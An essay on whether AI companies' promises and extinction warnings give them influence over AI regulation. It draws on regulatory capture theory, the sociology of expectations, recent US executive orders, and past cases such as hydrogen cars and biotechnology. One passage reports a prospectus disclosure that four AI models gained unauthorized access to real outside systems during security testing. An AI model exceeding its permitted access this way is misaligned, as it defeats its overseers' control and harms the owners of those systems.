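# How promises and warnings about AI affect who governs it

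## What is the argument that both hype and warnings serve AI companies?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) publicly promise large benefits from it, such as cures for diseases and faster economic growth, and also warn of serious harm, up to human extinction. Critics argue that both the promises and the warnings help the companies by attracting money and staff and by influencing which rules governments write for AI, or whether they write any. Defenders reply that the warnings are sincere, that they may well be true, and that giving them has been expensive. The dispute is about who governs AI, and much of its vocabulary comes from older research on how industries influence their regulators.

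Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public shows where the suspicion comes from. The company, which makes the Claude models, published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. In it, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section ran to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In November the company raised $81.3 billion, a record for a first share sale (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

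Amodei's estimate seems like a reason to stop developing AI, but the money is for continuing. Anthropic argues that if someone is going to build this technology, careful people should be among the leaders. Another explanation, from securities law, is that companies list every danger they can think of so that shareholders can't later complain of a surprise. Critics suspect that the warnings are good for business. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted two Axios columnists who wrote in December 2026 that AI companies were "begging to be slowed down or stopped". It added that perhaps the companies just wanted rules that would keep new competitors out.

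### The argument in premises

Critics usually state one half of the argument or the other. Joined together, the halves run like this:

1. Nobody knows yet how useful or how dangerous AI will become, and the companies that train the most capable models (frontier developers) know more about them than outsiders do.
2. Investors and lawmakers have to act before the facts are in, so what these companies predict affects what people fund and regulate now.

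The branch for promises:

3. Frontier developers promise enormous benefits.
4. Lawmakers who believe the promise see each restriction as a delay to those benefits.
5. They pass few rules, or weak ones, and the companies go on deciding for themselves.

The branch for warnings:

6. Frontier developers warn of catastrophe.
7. Lawmakers who believe the warning want strict rules, and they ask the people who seem to understand the danger best, many of whom work for the developers, what the rules should be.
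8. The rules that result carry costs that a large firm can absorb and a small one cannot.

The conclusion:

9. Either way, the companies that made the claims end up with more influence over AI than they would otherwise have had.

Premise 2 has a research tradition, the sociology of expectations, which studies how claims about a technology's future change what people do today. The branch for warnings has the louder advocates. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes the scholarly case that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, which entrenches the firms already established in the market. In a column for The Alpena News, *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the commentator Erick Erickson makes the popular case with the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, a US regulator that in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline).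 The branch for promises is closer to the complaint in *Organized Money* (Dayen and Stoller, 2026) that the AI giants want "all the money in the world, and absolutely no liability."

People who share this suspicion draw opposite conclusions about regulation. Dickinson wants lawmakers to do less. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks it is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, and objects only to leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

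The two branches of the argument also predict different laws. If promises shape policy, legislation should stay minimal, with little liability and a lot of trust in the rules companies set for themselves. If warnings shape it, there should be licences, compulsory tests and audits, written so that big firms pass and small ones struggle. A critic who accepts either outcome as confirmation has an argument that nothing could count against. The law professor Cary Coglianese describes the same problem with accusations against regulators in general. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, he observes that the left finds industry influence in weak laws and the right finds it in strict ones that burden small businesses.

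The claim about hype and the claim about warnings can each be tested against its own prediction. A strict law passed despite the developers' objections would count against both claims. So would a law that bound only the largest developers, if they had asked for it. A light national law that overrides tougher state laws is harder to classify, because a company could use both promises and warnings to argue for it.

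### Who could govern AI

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) defines governing as setting rules for how people may use systems and resources, enforcing those rules, settling disputes about them and holding violators to account. Governing does not require absolute control, and it often works through incentives such as fines and legal protection.

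Several bodies could govern AI, and most of them already do some of the work. Legislatures write statutes, and agencies fill in the details and enforce them. Courts decide who pays when a product does damage. Dickinson would leave most of the work to courts, arguing that general law on fraud, contracts and injuries already covers new machines. The companies govern whatever nobody else does, and may want to govern more. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the leading developers as creating a national self-governing structure.

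Outside evaluators could also help govern AI. Under Ball's proposal, the government would authorize and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from injury lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. That would move some decisions from courts to certifiers. The public governs indirectly, by voting and by commenting on the draft rules that US agencies have to publish.

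In the argument's conclusion, "influence over AI" can mean that a company gains power relative to its competitors or relative to the government. A costly licence may strengthen a large company against its competitors by driving out small firms, but weaken it against the government because it now answers to an agency that can refuse it permission.

### Regulatory capture, from Stigler onward

What the critics allege is usually called regulatory capture, an idea that predates the theory. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while its supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older.

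In 1971 the economist George Stigler made this a general theory. He argued that industries acquire regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. He saw protection from competitors as the main benefit, and his examples included state weight limits for trucks and licences for occupations. In Dickinson's telling, this happens because the gains from a bad rule go to a few firms with every reason to organize, while the costs fall on millions of people who each lose too little to bother. Stigler's later advice to researchers, to deduce a law's true purpose from its actual effects, did a lot of harm.

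In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard (2014) try to fix the concept of capture. They define it as the result or process by which regulation, in law or in application, is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the interest of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big business doesn't need to capture rules it created in the first place. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, creating the rules can also be capture, because the definition covers legislatures as well as agencies.

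The definition also covers the weakening of rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture to distinguish it from the entry-barrier capture that worried Stigler. In one of their examples, two federal banking agencies ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. In the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judge that industries now probably press for less regulation considerably more often than for more. Part of the reason is that every firm in an industry gains from lower costs, whereas an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others.

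The argument about promises therefore alleges corrosive capture, while the argument about warnings alleges entry-barrier capture. The accusation about warnings is more popular, though scholars think that kind of capture is rarer. Specialists in AI policy seem to agree with the scholars. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 of them, who mainly feared an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stresses some goals at the expense of others. In 15 of the interviews, agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider at all, came up as a channel of industry influence. These are a small group's informed opinions about what could go wrong, not a count of cases.

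The law professor James Kwak describes another form, cultural capture, in which regulators absorb the industry's view of the world and come to believe, without any bargain, that serving the industry serves the public. This could happen under the conditions in premise 7, where lawmakers learn about the danger from the developers.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it strong if it pushes a regulation's net benefit below the minimum that would justify the regulation, and weak if the regulation is still worth having. Finding some capture in an AI law would therefore not show that the country would be better off without the law. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation suffers from weak capture at worst.

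### Carpenter's test

Carpenter and Moss turn their definition into a standard of proof, which Carpenter develops further in a chapter of his own. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. give a defensible account of the public interest, specific enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong;
2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. show that the industry acted, with intent, to bring about the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

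The first requirement is the difficult one to apply to AI. An expensive licence may serve the public if the risk of catastrophe is substantial, even though it keeps small firms out, but if the risk is negligible, keeping them out is all it does. A critic who alleges regulatory capture through warnings therefore has to take some position on whether the warnings are true, and many do not.

Even famous cases fail to meet the third requirement. Carpenter and Moss think Erickson's example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, probably comes closest to passing the test in the United States, but they say that even there, proof that the airlines' own actions caused the policy remains elusive. Olney's letter is weaker evidence because it records only what a lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected of the commission and doesn't show what the commission did.

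Comparing what a firm wanted with what it got can be badly misleading. Every regulation moves money around, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. In 1927, for example, the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers attributed this to established stations that wanted no new competitors. When Moss and Jonathan Decker went through the record, they found essentially no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision, because it kept costs down and reception clear.

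The political scientist Nolan McCarty has also shown with a formal model that in complicated fields, where regulators need information that only the industry has, their decisions may look friendly to the industry even when they are pursuing the public interest. AI is about as complicated a field as regulators have met. Coglianese adds that lobbying is visible, but finding its influence requires estimating what officials would have done if nobody had lobbied them. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, argues from data on 41 regulations and guidance documents of the US Food and Drug Administration that those who lose a fight over a rule are more likely to call the process captured.

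Carpenter and Moss admit that a test this strict will miss some real cases of capture. An accusation that fails it is unproven but may still be true.

### Four questions about any promise or warning

Arguments about AI companies' motives tend not to separate whether a claim is true, whether the speaker believes it, whether the speaker gains from it, and whether it changed who governs AI.

Whether a promise or warning about AI is true depends on the technology. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, as Mills reported, that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Whether that happened doesn't depend on who profits from the disclosure. A speaker's incentives matter most when listeners have only the speaker's word. In that case, listeners have reason to look for other evidence, but not to assume the opposite is true.

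The evidence on whether the warnings are sincere is mixed. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* described an Anthropic researcher who quit before the share sale, warning that the labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague who put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. The researcher gave up a job, so the warning was probably sincere, but the resignation is weaker evidence about the executives who stayed. Mills called the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus the wildest in the history of such filings. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who takes extinction risk seriously, found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was playing the danger down "quite a lot" and trying to sound as normal as possible. They can both be right, since Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz was comparing it with its own beliefs as he understands them.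 But if the warnings were advertising aimed at investors, it would be odd for the company to mute them in the document that sells the shares. They could still be aimed at lawmakers or recruits.

It is harder than it looks to show that AI companies gain from warnings. Investors put up $81.3 billion after reading the warning, but they may have done so despite it. Any gain must also be weighed against losses. Nolan reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, including domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The order followed that refusal rather than a warning about extinction, so it bears more on whether the company will accept losses for its principles than on whether warnings are profitable.

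Only the last of the four questions is about government, and Carpenter's test applies mainly to that one. Any combination of answers is possible. Suppose a warning is true, the executive who gives it believes it, and the legislature responds by requiring a licence that only three companies can afford. If those companies never pushed for that result, Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture, even though small firms would be shut out of the market.

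## How do promises about a technology win money and favourable rules?

For a promise about a technology to win money or favourable rules, a claim about the future has to change a decision today. Since the 1990s, researchers in the sociology of expectations have tried to explain how this happens, mostly in fields that attract much less excitement than AI. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip studied membranes, thin barriers that let some substances through and hold others back. Engineers already used membranes for separate jobs, such as taking salt out of water and cleaning the blood of kidney patients. At first, "membrane technology" existed as a single field with a great future mainly in the way people talked.

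Van Lente and Rip describe how such talk becomes a real field as a promise-requirement cycle:

1. Someone claims that a technology could do something valuable. With membranes, the claim was that they could take over separation work in many industries.
2. Others accept the claim and write it into their agendas. Companies start projects, funding bodies set up programmes, and scientists who used to describe their work in other terms now present it as membrane research.
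3. The promise becomes a requirement. Researchers who took the money have to deliver what the claim described, and a company with no membrane project has to explain why not.
4. Work on the requirement produces partial results and new problems, and researchers build their next promises on them.

Once a promise has become a requirement, people act on it whether or not they believe it. A manager who doubts that membranes will ever be profitable may still start a project because competitors have started one. The researchers get money and some protection from interference, and must produce results in return. Van Lente also saw this within a single company, the Dutch chemical firm Akzo, where expectations shaped a project's research agenda and protected the project.

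People are more likely to accept a promise about a technology if it addresses a problem they already consider urgent and if the person making it has a record of success. If ministers accept that a technology will bring growth or security, removing obstacles to it becomes part of their job, and those obstacles may include regulation.

### Promises that change what people do

In 2006, Mads Borup and colleagues gave the field its standard definition of technological expectations, "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". They also call expectations performative, meaning that expectations help bring about the situations they describe. The familiar example is Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling. The prediction held for decades partly because chip makers and their suppliers planned for the doubling,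 each assuming that the others would keep up.

A promise can also change what people do without coming true, or spread widely and change very little. *Expectations of artificial intelligence and the performativity of ethics* (Kerr, Barry and Kelleher, 2020) uses the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's distinction between generic performativity, where people adopt a new vocabulary but carry on as before, and effective performativity, where the vocabulary makes a difference in practice. To show that promises win favourable rules, a critic needs evidence of effective performativity. A quote from a minister repeating a company's phrases is evidence only of the generic kind.

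### Confidence and distance from the laboratory

While studying the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, MacKenzie also noticed that people's confidence in a technology varies with their distance from the work. The engineers who built and tested the systems knew how many assumptions went into an accuracy figure. Outsiders who opposed the missiles or favoured a rival weapon also had doubts. The most confident people were the managers and officials in between, who were loyal to the programme and used its figures but didn't produce them. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

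Investors and ministers, who control the money, may not hear specialists' doubts about a technology. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain. They worried that hype would raise expectations they couldn't meet, but many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and secure funds. Specialists' public confidence is therefore a poor guide to what they privately expect. The interviews can't show how much money the exaggeration brought in.

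Dandurand, Claveau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise* that even technical specialists tend to underestimate how hard it is to move a technology out of a controlled setting, because they lack experience of the places where people will use it.

Forecasts are also bought and sold. Neil Pollock and Robin Williams have studied industry analysts, who sell advice on new technologies to companies, investors and governments, and who help to decide what an emerging field is called. The analyst firm Gartner is best known for its "hype cycle", a curve on which a technology rises to a peak of inflated expectations, falls into a trough of disillusionment and then climbs to a plateau of productivity. The curve can be read as a warning against hype, and Gartner presents it as an educational tool. Because it shows recovery after failure, it also lets a disappointed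 customer conclude that the technology is on schedule.

Kerr and colleagues traced consultants' forecasts into official documents. Forfás, an Irish policy agency, took its definition of "deep analytical talent" from a McKinsey study. The European Commission cited McKinsey and Accenture in its 2018 policy paper on AI. Accenture was then forecasting that AI would double economic growth by 2035. But a citation is weak evidence of influence, because governments also commission and quote consultants to support decisions they have already made.

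### An AI promise in a humanitarian organization

Dandurand and colleagues followed one promise about AI through almost all of the cycle. They spent 18 months, starting in September 2018, with a team at a large, unnamed humanitarian organization. They attended meetings, read budgets and funding applications, and conducted 11 interviews. The team was building an online map to give aid workers information during disasters.

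In September 2017 the team had applied to the organization's internal research fund, promising that AI would automate time-consuming tasks. According to the study, no AI component was working anywhere in the humanitarian sector at the time. One of the aid workers recalled that mentioning AI "gave us a certain credibility", whatever feature they had in mind. The fund paid, but asked how exactly AI would help. The team then promised two specific features, a chatbot and a tool that would find relevant files in the records of past missions.

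It delivered neither. The programmers found that an AI chatbot would be "too fragile" and switched to a simple keyword search, which the aid workers asked them to drop because it would have left staff sorting through too many messages. A consulting firm built the search tool, behind a button labelled "Analyze", but aid workers looking for information on missions in the Philippines got results about Rwanda. When the team next presented the project to potential sponsors, it showed a slide of the results it wished the tool had produced. The programmers predicted that the button would improve as the database grew, which was a new promise. The team eventually dropped the AI features and concentrated on the map, which the same aid worker still thought useful.

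The case shows that a promise can bring in money and then fail. It is weaker evidence of how much the promise helped to win the money, because the remark about credibility is a recollection from two years later and there was no identical application without AI for comparison. The researchers also helped to end the cycle they were observing by advising the team to spend its money on something else. And they assumed from the start that expectations of AI work like expectations of any other technology, which may not be true.

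### The promise of "ethical AI"

Kerr and colleagues studied the promise that people could design AI to be ethical, which was made largely in reply to criticism. They analysed 41 documents published since 2011 in the European Union, Britain and Ireland, from sources including research agencies, consultancies and whistle-blowers. In 2017 they also surveyed 164 visitors to an AI exhibition in Dublin. The visitors were young and well educated, and the researchers don't treat them as representative of the public.

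From 2016 onward, after revelations about surveillance and warnings from some famous people about superintelligent machines, ethics appeared throughout the documents. Some money followed, including an initial £5 million over five years for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute to work on the social and ethical side of AI. By comparison, the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, received about £90 million from the government. More than two-thirds of the visitors agreed that it is possible to design AI ethically. They most often chose industry (28%) when asked who controls the design of AI, and governments (23%) when asked who should be responsible for its impact.

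The study concludes that talk of ethical AI was "generically performative", meaning that the principles multiplied but few people knew how to apply them. As evidence, the researchers cite a standard manual for data-mining projects that mentions ethics once in 76 pages. But the manual dates from 2000, long before the talk began, so it can't show how practitioners responded. The researchers also ask whether the promise of ethical AI served mainly to reassure investors, governments and users. If it did, it didn't keep binding law away for long, because the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The talk may have seemed empty after four years because it needed eight to have an effect.

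### The race to lead in AI

The promise with the most visible effect on US policy is that the country that leads in AI will gain economic and military power over its rivals. People who make this promise usually add that the United States will lead only if its companies face little regulation. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a government could believe the promise and still supervise AI companies as closely as it supervises its weapons makers.

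President Trump accepted both claims. In January 2025 he revoked the previous administration's AI policy in an order about removing barriers to American leadership. In July he released the AI Action Plan, whose title began *Winning the Race*. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the plan called for examining and removing "onerous regulations" that hold back American leadership. The plan had no legal force of its own, but it put deregulation on the agendas of federal agencies, much as the early talk of membranes had put membranes on the agendas of research programmes.

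On the day he released the plan, Trump also ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies use to train and run their models. In November 2025 he directed federal computing resources to AI research for science. That order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), opens with the claim that America is in "a race for global technology dominance".

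In December 2025 the promise became a requirement, and it fell on the states. An order in the Federal Register (2025) said that to win the race, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", and that state laws stood in the way. It gave these instructions:

- The Attorney General was to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Secretary of Commerce was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal fund for broadband, as far as the law allowed.
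- Agencies were to consider giving other grants only to states that didn't pass such laws, or that agreed not to enforce them.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- Two presidential advisers were to draft a bill for Congress with the same effect on state AI laws in general. Lawyers call this preemption.

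The membrane researchers who made promises then had to keep them. The December order instead required states to avoid laws that the federal government found onerous, and it set no target or deadline for the AI companies. The companies could still end up with duties, because the order also called for the national framework to protect children and respect copyright, and a disclosure standard would presumably bind them.

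Despite the promise of winning, the draft bill had to leave in place state laws on child safety and on data centres, apart from general reforms to permits. States could therefore keep some control over data centres even if they lost control over AI models.

The order offered little evidence that state laws were slowing anyone down. It described only one, a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it said "may even force" models to give false results. It also said that 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on whether other countries are developing AI.

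A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the order's effect depended on judges, grant officers and Congress. The companies had lobbied for preemption, but the order doesn't show that they were behind it, because officials who want their country to be powerful could have thought of it themselves.

By June 2026 the administration regarded the claim about regulation as proven. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order issued that month, said that the United States leads because of its talent and "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The administration was now crediting the country's lead partly to light regulation, which in December it had presented as a condition for winning. Nothing had happened in those six months that could separate the effect of light regulation from that of talent.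 The same order said that advanced AI raised new national security issues that called for coordinated action by federal agencies, so high expectations of AI had become a reason for more government action as well as for less regulation.

On September 29, 2026, Trump made the technology's name a promise by ordering federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). He had suggested the name at the United Nations a week before, and it won 65% of more than 50,000 votes against "superior intelligence" in an online poll of his followers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The order followed a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord, as Compton (2026) reported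 in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Stanciuc saw the signature of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has warned about extinction from AI, among those on a page Trump posted.

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The order kept the existing legal definition of AI for its term "Super Intelligence", so the term covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set.

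So far, mostly the vocabulary has changed. Agencies have generally complied, but Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "AI" and "Super Intelligence" on official websites. Half of the 12 science projects in one Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had AI in their names. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the old term, and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would keep it too.

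The name could still affect the law. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. A different definition could change which systems a law covers. It could also cause problems for opponents of the technology such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants Congress to ban superintelligence and would have to explain that the ban wouldn't cover systems such as spam filters.

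### Could the promises simply be right?

A much simpler explanation for the support AI has won is that investors and officials believed accurate forecasts. Progress in 2026 makes this hard to dismiss. AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 2020 Kerr and colleagues wrote that the people warning about superintelligence were concerned with a future AI "which may never exist". Anyone who took that, or the button that confused Rwanda with the Philippines, as a sign that the large promises were empty would have predicted the next six years poorly.

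A promise can be accurate and also help bring about what it predicts. AI companies said that their models would become very capable, raised money on that promise, and spent much of the money on the computing power that made the models capable. The promise came true partly because investors paid for it in advance, so we can't tell from the outcome whether they were judging the evidence well or following each other.

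Other evidence could help show whether support comes from the technology itself or from promises about it. If support follows demonstrated results and shrinks when results disappoint, people are probably responding to the technology. The promise probably matters more if support arrives before any results and survives the failures. Researchers could send the same funding proposal to two groups of reviewers and mention AI in only one version, a comparison missing from the humanitarian case. They could also compare companies' private forecasts with what the companies tell lawmakers, since Galanos found specialists admitting to a gap between the two. Public forecasts with dates and numbers would also help, because outsiders can check their accuracy.

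The promise about the AI race makes three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The progress of 2026 strongly supports the claim that AI would become powerful. It lends some support to the claim that leading in AI brings national power, although solving a mathematics problem is not the same as gaining an advantage over a rival state. It hardly supports the claim that the United States needs light regulation to stay ahead. The December order couldn't repeal state laws, so the models improved while such laws were still on the books, though they might have improved faster without those laws. Testing this would require knowing whether companies had delayed models or kept them out of strict states, how many researchers they had moved to compliance work, and whether the American lead over China narrowed after a major state law took effect.

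The claim that there is a race may be the part most likely to become true because people make it. A Chinese official who reads in an American order that the two countries are competing for supremacy has a reason to speed up, whatever China had planned before. That would make the race more real, but it wouldn't show that state AI laws might cause the United States to lose it.

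## What did promises about earlier technologies do to the way they were governed?

Promises about older technologies are easier to judge than promises about AI, because enough time has passed to see which ones were kept. Hydrogen cars are the best case to start with, because carmakers promised them during a fight over a single rule and the regulator published its reasons for changing it. The histories of biotechnology and of AI research in the 1970s and 1980s provide better evidence of how promises affected funding than of how they affected rules.

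### Hydrogen cars and California's mandate

In 1990 General Motors unveiled a prototype electric car, the Impact. That year the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, ordered the seven largest carmakers to produce cars with no harmful exhaust. These zero-emission vehicles had to make up 2% of each company's California fleet from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. The rule didn't specify a technology, but the board expected battery-powered cars.

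The carmakers fought the requirements, and in 1996 they persuaded the board to drop all those that applied before 2003. In return, they agreed to put more than 1,800 battery cars on California's roads by the end of 2000. GM built only about 1,000 of the EV1, the production version of the Impact, and scrapped most of them.

Carmakers next promised hydrogen fuel cell cars, which make their own electricity from hydrogen and emit only water. In 1999 DaimlerChrysler, Ford and GM each announced that they would sell hydrogen cars by 2004, and Toyota and Honda made similar announcements two years later, according to Melton, Axsen and Sperling (2016), in *Moving beyond alternative fuel hype to decarbonize transportation*. From 1999 to 2003 carmakers unveiled about 15 hydrogen prototypes a year. Bakker and van Lente (2009), in *Fuelling or Charging Expectations?*, point out that engineers learn from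 prototypes, but companies also use them to persuade governments that they are working on a clean car and have chosen a workable technology. Their count of prototypes since the 1960s shows that electric models disappeared from carmakers' portfolios at the end of the 1990s, just as hydrogen models multiplied.

GM and DaimlerChrysler also sued, arguing in federal court in 2002 that the mandate's credits for gasoline-electric hybrids amounted to a fuel economy rule, which federal law doesn't let a state make. The judge thought they would probably win and barred the board from enforcing its latest version of the mandate on 2003 and 2004 model-year cars.

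In April 2003 the board rewrote the mandate. A carmaker could keep to the old percentages or choose a new path based on fuel cells. The California Air Resources Board's *ARB Modifies Zero-Emission Vehicle (ZEV) Regulation* gave the number of fuel cell cars that the large companies would have to build between them on the new path:

- about 250 by 2008
- 2,500 from 2009 to 2011
- 25,000 from 2012 to 2014
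- 50,000 from 2015 to 2017

They could substitute battery cars for up to half of these, and cover the rest of their obligation with hybrids and very clean gasoline cars.

The California Air Resources Board's *The 2003 Amendments to the California Zero Emission Vehicle Program Regulations* (2004) explains the board's reasons. A mid-size battery car cost about $17,000 more to make than a gasoline car, and the difference would still be $7,000 to $9,000 if factories made more than 100,000 battery packs a year. But the document also described fuel cell cars as "far more costly than battery EVs" at that stage and clearly not ready for volume production. The board gave them their own path because carmakers seemed to believe in them. It wanted a plan that took into account "the desire of vehicle manufacturers" to concentrate on fuel cells, and its staff fully expected the technology to reach the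 market.

The board was much more careful about batteries than about fuel cells. It hired a specialist who had made more than 50 visits to carmakers and battery developers, and he found no breakthrough that would make batteries cheap. For fuel cells, the board relied largely on the companies' confidence and arranged for an independent panel to report later.

This is strong evidence that a promise affected a rule, although the promise wasn't the only cause. The board also faced a court order and high battery costs. Carmakers had won a delay in 1996, before they promised hydrogen cars, so they might well have won another without the promise. The promise probably had more effect on the kind of relief they got than on whether they got any. Press enthusiasm is a less likely cause, because the *New York Times* articles that Melton and colleagues analysed were most favourable to hydrogen between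 2004 and 2007, after the board had voted.

The new path was also stricter in one way, because it required 250 fuel cell cars. California Air Resources Board staff estimated that if every company kept to the old percentages and traded its saved credits, none would need to build another zero-emission car until 2009. The board also rejected a petition that, by its staff's calculation, would have let carmakers delay building more until 2017.

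### Trying to hold the carmakers to it

Staff had suggested leaving the targets for 2009 to 2011 open until the expert panel reported. The board refused, after many people warned that without a number, carmakers would do little research and then tell the panel that no more progress had been possible. As the promise-requirement cycle predicts, the board turned the carmakers' promise into an obligation with quantities and dates.

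The board later cut the number of zero-emission cars it required and let companies make up the difference with 58,000 plug-in hybrids, which also burn gasoline, Automotive Fleet reported. In 2009 the US energy secretary, Steven Chu, told Congress that a mass market for hydrogen cars was unlikely within 20 years. Almost no hydrogen cars had reached American buyers by 2013, when seven large carmakers promised them again.

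The promise also attracted federal money. In 2003, President George W. Bush proposed $1.3 billion for hydrogen research. The Energy Department's annual spending on hydrogen and fuel cells rose from $65 million in 2000 to $330 million in 2007, then fell by more than two-thirds over the next six years.

Established carmakers gained most of the influence over the rule. Bakker and van Lente found that these companies had built nearly all the hydrogen prototypes, while both start-ups and large firms built battery cars. This was probably because only a large company could spend millions or billions on research with no foreseeable return. Fuel cells therefore suited the established carmakers, whether or not they considered this when they chose hydrogen. In *Dominance in the prototyping phase*, Bakker, Meeus and van Lente (2012) attribute the companies' convergence on a single hydrogen design partly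 to regulatory pressure. The mandate had therefore helped to produce the promise about hydrogen that later led to changes in the mandate.

People who wanted electric cars still made some gains. Sperling, who worked on the study of fuel hype, argues in Davis Vanguard's *The Mandate Might Be Cancelled, but Net Zero Lives On* (2026) that the mandate forced carmakers to build early electric prototypes and pushed governments to invest in battery research. *Exploring car manufacturers' responses to technology-forcing regulation* (Wesseling, Farla and Hekkert, 2015) used patents, sales and records of political activity to trace carmakers' strategies from 1990 to 2013. Over that period, the companies moved from protecting their existing business toward creating something new.

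### Biotechnology and tailored drugs

Around the year 2000, academics, consultants, companies and governments were promoting a "biotech revolution" that would speed up drug discovery, improve health care and make economies grow. The promise won political support and a lot of money. BioEdge, a news site about bioethics, reported that the British prime minister, Tony Blair, had made biotechnology a key part of his science policy and that Californians had approved $3 billion over ten years.

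Nightingale and Martin (2004), in *The myth of the biotech revolution*, found that the industry's research output had failed to keep pace with its research spending on a range of measures. They described "a substantial mismatch" between the real world and what policymakers, consultants and social scientists expected. A longer 2007 study with the same main title called the idea of a revolution a misleading basis for policy because it overestimated the speed and extent of change.

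These comparisons are good evidence that there was no revolution, but weaker evidence that biotechnology didn't help. Drug discovery may have been getting harder for other reasons, and output might have been even lower without the new methods. Drugs also take many years to develop, so some of the spending hadn't had time to produce results.

Pharmacogenetics, the use of genetic tests to develop and prescribe drugs, shows how a promise can organize a field with little or no working technology on the market. The field was in that state in the early 2000s, when Hedgecoe and Martin studied it in *The Drugs Don't Work*, and people were arguing about what the technology would become. A company could look for new drugs that suited particular genetic groups, for example, or test patients late in clinical trials to find those who responded well. These plans required different research and partners,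 so a company had to commit to one before it could see results.

Some of the evidence for the promise was poor. In 1995 researchers reported that Alzheimer's patients with a gene variant called APOE4 responded less well to the drug tacrine. Hedgecoe's *Pharmacogenetics as Alien Science* found that review papers kept citing this result as a sign of what personalized medicine could do, although most Alzheimer's specialists had rejected it. This resembles MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which people at some distance from the work are more confident than those doing it. Hedgecoe's *The Politics of Personalised Medicine* also describes a gap between the technology's supporters in industry and the people who used it in clinics.

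Ethicists got a say early on. In *Bioethics and the reinforcement of socio-technical expectations*, Hedgecoe (2010) concludes that bioethics reinforced expectations about the technology, though it might have been expected to slow things down. Someone who debates the fair use of a genetic test before it works can easily give the impression that the test is on its way.

Rules that the biotech promise changed are harder to find. Companies still had to put new drugs through clinical trials, and enthusiasm for genetics was little help if the trials went badly. California's board, by contrast, had only forecasts to go on in 2003 when it had to decide how many clean cars companies would be able to build in 2012. Promises probably have the most influence over rules that officials must write before the technology exists.

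### AI's first disappointment

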